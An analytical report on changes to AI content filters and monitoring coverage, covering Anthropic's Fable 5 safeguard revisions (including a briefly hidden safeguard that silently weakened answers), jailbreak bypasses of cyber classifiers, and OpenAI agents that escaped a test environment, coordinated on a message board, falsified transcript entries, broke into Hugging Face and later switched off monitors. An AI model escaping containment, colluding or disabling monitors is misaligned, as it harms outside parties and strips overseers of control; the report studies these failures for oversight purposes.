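Some customers contract for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store the content of their requests and answers. Donoher's incident reports show why a company might want this, since they described injuries to people who presumably never agreed to let a software provider keep the details. A log of such requests could be stolen, or read by people with no reason to see it. But without a log, nobody can later check what a filter missed.

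OpenAI's rules for its cyber models show one way to handle the conflict. In addition to suspending access past a threshold, OpenAI checks individual requests from customers with zero data retention. A flagged request can return an error, even partway through a streamed answer. OpenAI doesn't explain the additional check on that page, but the reason is probably that reviewers can't go back to a conversation that wasn't kept. A mistaken flag can therefore interrupt the customer's work instead of wasting a reviewer's time.

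Customers can also send OpenAI a stable identifier for each end user. This reduces privacy because OpenAI can link each person's requests over time, but it means OpenAI may suspend only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, an entire organisation can lose access because of one employee. A customer who wants both Trusted Access and zero data retention must arrange the retention terms separately, because approval for one does not automatically include the other.

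Customers can detect many filter changes without storing conversations. They can log the time of each request, the category and score the filter returned, the action it took and the name of the responding model. Such a log would have exposed the Codex rerouting. A fixed test set can consist entirely of invented prompts, so Donoher could have tracked the Azure filter with a made-up incident report. These records still need protection, because an entry showing that a particular employee triggered a self-harm filter is sensitive even if the message is gone.

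If content is not stored, nobody can later measure the filter's catch rate on live traffic. An operator could have a separate model label a random sample as it arrives and keep only the totals. Pinterest estimates prevalence in a similar way, but stores the items. The totals would give a rough estimate of missed harm, but people could not check the model's labels, and any kind of harm the labelling model failed to recognise would go unrecorded.

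Where the law leaves the choice open, a reasonable compromise is for the customer to store the content itself, encrypted, for a short period. OpenAI already recommends that customers keep audit logs when automated systems can take sensitive cybersecurity actions. Such logs would also help a customer contest a mistaken suspension when the provider has kept nothing. The customer should keep them longer than it normally takes to notice a fault in the filter. If a company ran a test set weekly and kept 30 days of logs, it could run the affected requests through a working filter after finding that its own had weakened.

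## Claude Fable 5: a filter revised in public

Microsoft publishes no changelog for Azure's content filter, according to the answer Donoher received. Anthropic has been more open about Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. It announced four revisions to the model's filters over the next three months. Its blog posts and its system card, the safety document it publishes with each major model, explain most of what changed and why. All the published figures in the following table come from Anthropic.

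| Date | Change | Published figure | Missing figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch with broad filters, one of them hidden | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | Share of fallbacks that were mistakes |
| June 11 | Hidden safeguard made visible | None | Traffic affected by the visible version |
| July 1 | New cyber classifier | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked | Increase in false positives |
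| August 7 | Biology rules rewritten, classifier retrained | Biology fallbacks down about 85% | Harmful requests missed |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1 allowed to look for software vulnerabilities | Cyber interventions down about 60% | Harmful requests missed |

### Broad filters at launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few vetted partners for defensive cybersecurity and Fable 5 to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers check Fable 5 for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, the extraction of a model's abilities to train a competing one. When a classifier fires in one of Anthropic's apps, the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal with a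 reason by default but can opt in to the fallback, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains.

Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly and accepted that the filters would be too broad. It said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that the filters interrupted by mistake. The figure also depends on session length. A filter that fires at random on one request in 200 would interrupt about 5% of ten-request sessions.

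The average fallback rate is of little use to a biologist because fallbacks are concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, saw Fable 5 fall back on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

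Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. Anthropic may already have adjusted the filter, although randomness in the classifier could also have produced the different results. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes a statement from that week in which Anthropic said it was tuning its biology and cyber classifiers to trigger less often on harmless requests. Anthropic's later posts do not record when it did so or by how much.

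At launch, the evidence about what harm the filters missed came from people trying to break them. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if its safeguards were absent. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test. Fable 5 complied with none of another outside tester's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic did not say in the announcement how many requests the tester made. These tests show that the filters were hard to defeat, but they don't measure what share of harmful requests the filters catch in real traffic.

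### The safety margin

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this overblocking a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier underrates, including those that an attacker has disguised. For example, a classifier might normally give harmful cyber requests a score of at least 0.8, while the operator sets the threshold at 0.5. If an attacker lowers a request's score from 0.8 to 0.6 by rewording it, the filter still blocks it. A threshold of 0.75 would have let it through. The drawback of the lower threshold is that a weaker model answers harmless requests that score between 0.5 and 0.75.

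Anthropic also uses the margin to judge how serious a jailbreak is. A minor jailbreak gets a probably harmless request past the filter, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. A count of jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of a filter with a wide margin, because many may reach only content that the operator blocked as a precaution. But the classification depends on Anthropic's own view of what is probably harmless, and the US government apparently took a different view in June.

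### A safeguard that users could not see

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that Anthropic's launch post left out a fourth category. The 319-page system card disclosed that Anthropic was also restricting help with developing frontier LLMs, including work on pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards.

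Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but deliberately less well, and Anthropic would not tell the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage. Its original wording, which thezvi also quotes, listed three possible methods: modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's internal signals as it runs (steering vectors), and retraining a small part of the model.

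Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that the company stressed its restrictions "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work". However, the effect on a few customers could have been large. About 30% of the affected organisations' requests would have received weakened answers if they sent an average amount of traffic (0.03% ÷ 0.1%), or about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

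Researchers and developers objected within hours, and Anthropic reversed the policy late on June 10. The company apologised and said "We made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories.

The system card's changelog for June 11 records this reversal and lists the passages that Anthropic rewrote, which is more than Donoher could get from Microsoft. But the revised description of the safeguard omits the original wording and the 0.03% estimate, and it gives no estimate for the visible version. Although xAI's prompt history on GitHub was incomplete, it kept the old text of each published prompt.

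### The dispute over hiding it

Anthropic argued for hiding the filter because a visible one has to block more of the harmless requests around its target, since each refusal helps an attacker reword the request. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that hiding the filter had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives", and warned that the visible version would produce more.

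A secret filter takes more attempts to detect than a visible one, which a tester would notice on the first attempt. If the full model completes 70% of a set of programming tasks and the weakened one 50%, a tester needs about 90 attempts with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. But secrecy would have been least effective against the organisations most able to build a competing model. A large AI company could easily pay for a few hundred attempts, and Anthropic had disclosed in the system card what to look for. A university researcher who wanted to know whether the safeguard had spoiled an experiment would have had to do the same work on a much smaller budget.

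The hidden safeguard would also have corrupted published research. Artificial Analysis included fallback answers from Opus 4.8 in a blended score for Fable 5, while Vals AI published one set of scores with the fallback answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. They could make these choices because they knew which answers came from the fallback. Under the hidden safeguard, they would have recorded deliberately weakened answers as Fable 5's normal output. Comparing the requested model's name with the one in the response exposed the Codex rerouting, but that check would presumably have found nothing wrong here because Fable 5 was still answering.

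The loss of trust was wider than the 0.03% estimate suggests. According to Understanding AI, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that a model that "gets less intelligent automatically without notifying me is categorically misaligned". Anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic had weakened it.

False positives would have been harder to correct, too. A user who sees a fallback after asking about protein can complain, but a cancer researcher who gets subtly worse code for an AI tool has no reason to suspect the filter. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, used the example of AI for cancer research in his criticism. Anthropic's claim of very few false positives would have rested entirely on its own measurements.

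Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so making the safeguard visible did not satisfy them. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, which would increase the imbalance of power, Goldman reports. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the category. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by contrast, defends Anthropic's right to refuse help to competitors and criticises only the secrecy, which it calls a serious mistake.

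Secrecy is easier to defend when it doesn't affect the answer. A company can keep its thresholds private or flag a conversation for review without telling the user, and neither changes the answer the user gets. Anthropic could have refused these requests openly and searched the Fable 5 traffic, all of which it was storing for 30 days, for accounts that kept rewording them. Alternatively, it could have disclosed each hidden intervention after a few weeks, which would have slowed attackers while letting researchers discard the affected results. But the disclosure would have come too late for anyone who had already used the weakened code, so open refusal was the better choice.

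### Export controls and the July classifier

On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not give specific details of its national security concern.

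The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later said that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and it named eight models that could produce the same demonstration. Its post includes neither the Amazon report nor detailed test results, so outsiders can't check how similar the models' answers were.

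Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in the report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but did not say how many it had tested. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence would take about 300 attempts without a failure. The figure covers only that technique, not harmful cyber requests in general. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt would give someone who made 100 independent attempts a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic said that when the classifier failed to block the technique, the model might give information, but too little detail to help an attacker.

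By Anthropic's own account, the new classifier may have prevented very little harm. Requests it blocks go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration unless its own safeguards stopped it. The new classifier also flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of this increase, though it could probably have estimated it by running both classifiers on the requests from June 9 to 12, which it should still have had at the end of June.

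Before launch, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards. After the suspension, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the June safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". This is the tested company's own summary, and it gives no numbers and doesn't show how much the new classifier improved on the old one. The praise also makes the suspension harder to understand, because it covers the safeguards that were in place when the government acted.

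Anthropic has promised to give government testers early access to future safeguards as well as models. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak's rating would depend on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. The scale would also help determine when an emergency change is justified, since Anthropic plans to start deploying fixes for the worst jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

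Days after Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The coding complaints fit the change Anthropic had announced. The biology complaints may not have reflected any change, because Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions from the start. Users had been able to use the model for only three days before the suspension, and without a fixed test set from those days, they could not easily tell whether the biology filter had changed.

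### Rewriting the rules for biology

Anthropic had made the biology filter very broad because it believed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed the filter in August. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules that distinguish content to block from content to allow, and described benign uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts to comment. It then created new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content.

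Retraining can separate requests that no change of threshold could. These invented scores show how.

| Request | Old classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a blood test result | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Homework on how cells make protein | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Professional virology research | 0.70 | 0.90 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the old classifier blocks all three requests. Raising the threshold to 0.72 would let through the homework and the virology research but still block the blood test. No threshold would allow both harmless requests and block the research, because the old classifier gives the blood test a higher score than the research. The retrained classifier has learned from examples labeled as allowed under the new rules, so it can separate the harmless requests from the research at the original threshold.

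A retrained classifier needs more testing than a changed threshold. When an operator raises a threshold, verdicts can change only from blocked to allowed, and the operator can calculate the new catch rate from scores it already has for a labelled test set. Retraining can change verdicts in both directions, including on subjects that nobody considered when writing the rules, so the operator has to run the whole test set again. The operator also has to keep the old classifier in case it needs to undo the retraining, whereas reversing a threshold change requires only the old number.

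New rules also change what counts as a mistake. Blocking "What is protein?" is correct under a rule to block almost all biology, but it is a false positive under the August rules. To compare false positive rates before and after the change, Anthropic would have to judge both versions of the classifier against the same rules, as Pinterest does.

The August post says that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across Anthropic's products in its tests. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% as a fall in how often the filter fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These results could be very different. For example, if 700 of every 1,000 fallbacks had come from such benign requests and 300 from professional research that Anthropic still blocks, an 85% fall in the first group would cut it to 105 and the total to 405, an overall reduction of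 about 60%.

The body of the August post gives no miss rate for either version of the classifier. The reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure misses, because switching the filter off would have reduced fallbacks by 100%. Anthropic could estimate how many harmful requests its change lets through by having experts review a random sample of the requests that the old classifier blocked and the new one allows. If there were 8,500 such requests and the experts found nothing harmful in a sample of 300, the true share would probably be below 1%, or fewer than 85 requests. The sample would not include harmful requests that both classifiers miss. Publishing the overall result would help attackers little, although a breakdown by topic might show them where to try.

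By August, Anthropic had also changed the fallback for biology from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. It says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. A better fallback does more for a user whose request was wrongly blocked, but may also give more help to someone whose request was rightly blocked. Because an operator can change a filter's effect this way without altering its classifier, rules or threshold, a change record should also include the fallback model.

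### Looser cyber rules in September

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 and allowed general users to search for software vulnerabilities with it, though not to develop exploits. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, and the July classifier had blocked it. A tester who repeated the Amazon test on Fable 5.1 without knowing the new rules might report a failure in a filter that was working as intended.

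Anthropic first said that the new cyber safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before". Later in the same post, it said that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session. These are different measures, because interventions include correct blocks. Some of the reduction came from allowing requests that the old rules prohibited. The post does not give the share of harmful requests that the new filter misses.

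In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because the model has greater cyber capabilities. This can be consistent with the fall in interventions, because vulnerability discovery is now allowed, which removes many blocks, even though the filter may be stricter about requests that resemble exploit development. Anthropic commissioned tests from two outside organisations and automated testing from the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It did not say in the announcement whether CAISI had tested the new cyber rules.

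Anthropic also changed its logging coverage. In June it had required 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic, saying the data would help it detect new jailbreaks, find attacks spread across many requests and reduce false positives. With the release of Fable 5.1, it allowed eligible business customers to use both models with zero data retention. This arrangement is to last until Anthropic finishes a system that stores the data on the customer's cloud infrastructure. Under that system, the customer will by default do any human review.

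The new policy addresses a real privacy concern, but it means Anthropic loosened the cyber filter while giving up stored conversations that could have shown what the filter was missing.

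## OpenAI's Hugging Face incident: monitoring that did not reach the activity

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had most of the records it needed, but nobody examined them in time. Anthropic's decision to let some customers opt out of data retention created a different problem, because it gave up records the company might have needed later.

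The incident involved missing monitoring coverage and unheeded alerts. No published account shows that anyone had changed a monitoring setting beforehand. OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026 says that the company deliberately ran such tests without its production classifiers, and that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on other work. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool on July 19. But the tool had already raised an alert that day, and OpenAI does not report that the agents changed the tool.

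### Eight weeks of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent tries to exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI ran it in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The table follows OpenAI's chronology, which begins with earlier research.

| 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and unauthorised internet access | No action reported |
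| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | An internal software service had failed, and responders found an administrator-level compromise | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | No alert reported while agents reached the internet and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | None |
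| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion | Asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data |
| July 19–20 | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Stopped the tests and found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion |

The June 27 alert came two weeks before the intrusion. Responders investigated and found that agents in the test were using a message board. OpenAI does not explain why on-call staff let the test continue. One plausible reason is that a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce suspicious activity, so an alert from it looks like a false alarm.

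A team had seen the agents' message board in May, and responders identified it again in June. Yet OpenAI says that on July 5 and 6 the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that the board existed, or that the agents' communication mattered. The July repair closed the weaknesses that responders had found, but the agents still had the same kinds of task, some of them probably impossible, and the same incentive to cheat. The agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart.

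The Axios article *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that OpenAI had missed several warnings or failed to act on them. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some of the signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### Recorded but not examined

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. The transcripts contained the agents' actions and their chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

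To find out how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, and about 7% of them contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently in small experiments. Even so, three people with a great deal of help from AI reconstructed most of the attack in six days.

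Logging coverage was therefore high. Monitoring coverage, the share of activity that a monitor examines as well as records, depended on the monitor. The security tool watched networks and accounts, so it could show that an agent had made an unusual connection but not why. A monitor that read the agents' chain of thought could have shown why, because they discussed their plans to cheat quite openly there. OpenAI had such monitors but had mainly used them on its staff's coding agents. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), which covers a later company post, they were not active in these evaluations. Reporting only logging coverage would have made a company look well protected despite this gap.

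Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate because it failed to warn the researchers running the test. That criticism is fair for July, but in late May and June people did see what was happening, and better software alone would not have changed their decisions.

### Would production guardrails have caught it?

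OpenAI argues that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It gives three pieces of evidence of varying strength.

OpenAI's cyber classifiers would have flagged high-risk answers in the test, probably a great many, because the agents were assigned to write exploits. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 and the classifiers flagged every one, the 700 that attacked Hugging Face would be 3.5% of the flagged agents. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the classifiers, but thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions. Blocking those actions would have stopped much of both the attack and the test.

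OpenAI also found that the system prompt and surrounding software it uses in production could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task more than a hundredfold. These preliminary experiments tested prevention rather than detection, and a hundredfold reduction may be too small at this scale. Suppose that one agent in 100 would start an attack under test conditions and one in 10,000 under production conditions. With 20,000 agents acting independently, there would still be an 86% chance that at least one started an attack. In July the agents were not independent, and over 90% of those already established on the message board quickly joined in.

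The best evidence that the activity could have been detected comes from tests of auto-review, in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they take effect. OpenAI says auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. An intrusion takes many steps, so flagging most of the dangerous ones should be enough to raise an alarm. But OpenAI does not say how many runs it tested or how often auto-review flags harmless actions.

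If OpenAI's account is correct, its customers' everyday use was better protected than its own most dangerous tests. The model that led the attack was an unreleased prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some agents had far larger reasoning budgets than customers get. OpenAI intended isolation to make up for the missing guardrails, but the isolation failed, and the remaining monitors could not identify what the agents were trying to do.

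OpenAI had a good reason to switch off blocking, since a classifier that blocks exploit writing makes it impossible to measure how well a model writes exploits. That reason doesn't apply to detection, because a classifier can log a request without blocking it, and a chain-of-thought monitor can operate without interrupting the run until someone decides to intervene. Internal tests therefore don't need every production guardrail, but they need at least as much detection as production, with rules that distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else.

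### What happens when coverage falls

Suppose a company monitors 90% of its agent runs, its monitors flag 95% of the incidents in those runs, and staff review 80% of the flags within a day. If the stages are independent, the company reviews 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68%, of incidents within a day. If it monitors only 60% of runs, that share falls to 46%.

| Of 1,000 incidents | 90% coverage | 60% coverage |
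|---|---|---|
| In monitored runs | 900 | 600 |
| Flagged | 855 | 570 |
| Reviewed within a day | 684 | 456 |
| Not seen in time | 316 | 544 |

Alerts fall by a third although the monitor has not changed. Precision can stay level, as it did when the hypothetical chat service stopped logging half its traffic. A fixed test set would still show a catch rate of 95%, because it tests the monitor, not the runs that never reach it. Below-threshold sampling also misses those runs if it draws only from monitored ones.

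The smaller queue can make the review team look better. If reviewers could handle 80% of the old alerts, they can handle all of the new ones. The company would then see 57% of incidents in time instead of 46%. That is still worse than before, but its dashboard would show reviews within a day rising from 80% to 100%.

A fall in alerts can also influence decisions about a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks misbehaviour flags during training and uses them in deciding whether to continue a run. If monitoring stopped covering a third of the activity halfway through a run, the model would seem to be improving.

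The assumption of independence is optimistic, because incidents tend to concentrate in unusual work. If the unmonitored 10% of runs contained half of all incidents, the company would see only 38% of incidents in time. In ExploitGym, for example, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A monitor that covered only the other 700 tasks would have had 78% coverage but reached just 7% of the tasks discussed.

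The calculation also covers only whether an incident is seen, not whether it is stopped. It would count June 27 as a success because a tool flagged the activity and people reviewed it. If reviewers make the right decision half the time, the original 68% falls to 34%. The chain-of-thought monitors had zero coverage in July, so no improvement in the later stages could have helped.

### The promised changes

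OpenAI promised to extend chain-of-thought monitoring to training and evaluation, and aimed eventually to cover all work in which a model can use tools. It also promised to add a common baseline of network and account monitoring across its research systems, and automated checks that the controls were working.

The new rules for alerts address June 27 more directly. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and to page them at any hour for the most severe cases. If the teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. In June, staff let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, that reason would not be enough. OpenAI was also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers a page. It would also add a procedure for misbehaving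 models to its incident response plan. The procedure would specify which teams must take part and who may pause work or approve restarting it, the kind of decision made before the July 7 restart.

Wijk and colleagues did not evaluate any of these plans. Their agreement with OpenAI put the effectiveness of its safeguards and planned fixes out of scope, and they did not see its technical report before publication. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says voluntary investigations of such incidents left important questions open. It recommends that companies report near misses, including those in internal tests, and that someone check whether they make the fixes they promise.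 The May and June warnings would be obvious candidates for such reports.

### What OpenAI has done since

In September, a model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1. The response was much better than the one in June, but one detected escape can't show how many others the monitors missed.

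OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that this was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation had been published. OpenAI had studied the incident closely while improving the monitors, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar behaviour. It also can't show what on-call staff would have done with the alert.

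The new system includes a form of below-threshold sampling. Its first stage uses low-compute classifiers to examine a model's internal signals, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to a more thorough reviewer. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that frontier training runs and internal coding traffic go straight to the reviewer. For other work, an episode the classifiers miss has a 5% chance of being sampled. If an agent misbehaved in 20 such episodes, each sampled separately, there would be a 64% chance that at least one reached the reviewer.

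Coverage now depends on how capable the model is. OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship when it launched in September. It monitors "most" workloads for models that are less capable than Astra but more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack, probably belongs in this middle group, and the prototype that led the attack was of similar size. The published rule therefore may not guarantee coverage if OpenAI repeats the test with similar models.

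In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing ordinary engineering work had switched off a monitor in one case and the monitor's alerts in another. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) adds that OpenAI found several cases in which agents launched new work with monitoring off. Unlike the July incident, these cases involved a changed setting. OpenAI acknowledged a gap in enforcement. It plans to require a documented safety case for monitoring each category of work and to automatically terminate work that falls short.

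According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 18 the company was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. That is close to the August goal, but an outsider cannot track "most" from month to month. Coverage may also become less useful over time. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. That would lower the 95% in the calculation even if OpenAI monitored every run.

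### Coverage as a setting of its own

Coverage needs its own recorded value, owner and alarm, because a monitor's other measures can stay the same or improve when coverage falls. A company should calculate it by comparing two independent lists, one of all the runs that used a model and one of the runs each monitor received data from. A run that appears only on the first list is uncovered, whether a customer has switched off logging, a researcher has an exemption or an agent has disabled the monitor. The riskiest work needs a separate figure, because thousands of monitored routine coding sessions could keep the overall figure high even if a cyber test went unmonitored.

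The monitor's owner should be someone outside the team whose work it covers. That person would approve each exemption for a limited time and enter it in the change record, including exemptions for activity that was never monitored. Under this rule, OpenAI could still have run ExploitGym without its blocking classifiers, but someone would have had to accept in writing that no monitor was checking the agents' reasoning.

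The alarm should respond to coverage directly, because alert counts are too noisy. If a company normally gets 30 independent alerts a day, the fall from 90% to 60% coverage would reduce them to about 20, but even at 90% coverage, a day with 20 or fewer happens by chance about once a month. Comparing the two lists would show the missing runs the same day. The company should also send a harmless test event through each type of work and confirm that it reaches someone with the authority to stop the run, since on June 27 the alert arrived but the test carried on.

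## What standards and laws require to be logged and approved

OpenAI wrote its new rules on monitoring coverage itself after the Hugging Face incident, and it can rewrite them. Whether any outside rule would stop an AI operator from quietly weakening its monitors depends on the kind of system, who its customers are and where it operates. If the operator of the million-conversation chat service raised its filter threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, or stopped logging half its traffic, general security standards would come closest to requiring a record, an approval and a test for either change, although they were written with servers and firewalls in mind. AI laws mostly regulate broader matters, such as whether a system still meets EU requirements or whether a company has revised its published safety policy, and apply to a filter setting only indirectly.

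### Security standards for agencies and card payments

NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. US federal agencies must apply it to their systems, and cloud companies that sell to them generally must meet it too. Its main control on configuration changes, CM-3, requires an organisation to decide which types of change it will control. The organisation must then review each proposed change of those types for its effect on security and privacy, approve or reject it, document the decision and keep the record. An addition to CM-3, which federal agencies must apply to systems rated moderate or high impact, requires the organisation to test changes before finalising them. A separate control requires restricting who can make changes. xAI failed to restrict this when one employee edited Grok's prompt in February 2025.

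NIST's catalogue of controls describes configuration settings as parameters that affect a system's security, privacy or functionality. It doesn't mention classifier thresholds, but a filter threshold fits that description, so it is reasonable to infer that an agency should control it. However, the agency chooses which types of change to control, so it could list firewall rules and leave out filter thresholds. Cloudflare had a similar gap before its 2025 outages, when its staged releases covered new software but not configuration changes. NIST is developing versions of its controls for AI systems, called overlays, which could close the gap in the catalogue by naming filter settings.

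SP 800-53 is more specific about logs. It requires an organisation to list the types of event it records, explain why they are enough to support a later investigation, and review the list periodically. The organisation must also alert named staff when logging fails, and protect the logs and logging tools from unauthorised changes. An agency would therefore need a new justification to deliberately stop recording half its traffic, and should get an alert if it stopped recording that traffic by accident.

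The payment card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, has the most direct rule on switching off a log. The standard binds companies that handle card data, mainly through their contracts with banks and card networks. Their audit logs must record every time someone starts, stops or pauses logging, so an intruder who turns it off before stealing card numbers leaves at least one trace. The entries also show how long logging was off.

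Recording a random half of the traffic is a harder case because the log never stops, so an operator could argue that it had only changed what the log contains. Raising a filter threshold doesn't stop a log either, but PCI DSS also requires every change to a production system to have a documented reason, an assessment of its security impact, an approval, a test and a way to return to a secure state. That is change control in nearly every respect, and it would presumably cover a content filter in a card-payment system, though few chat filters are part of one.

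Neither standard specifies what a test of a content filter should measure. A security team could check that the filter still runs and blocks one obvious attack, then approve a threshold at which it misses 40% of harmful conversations.

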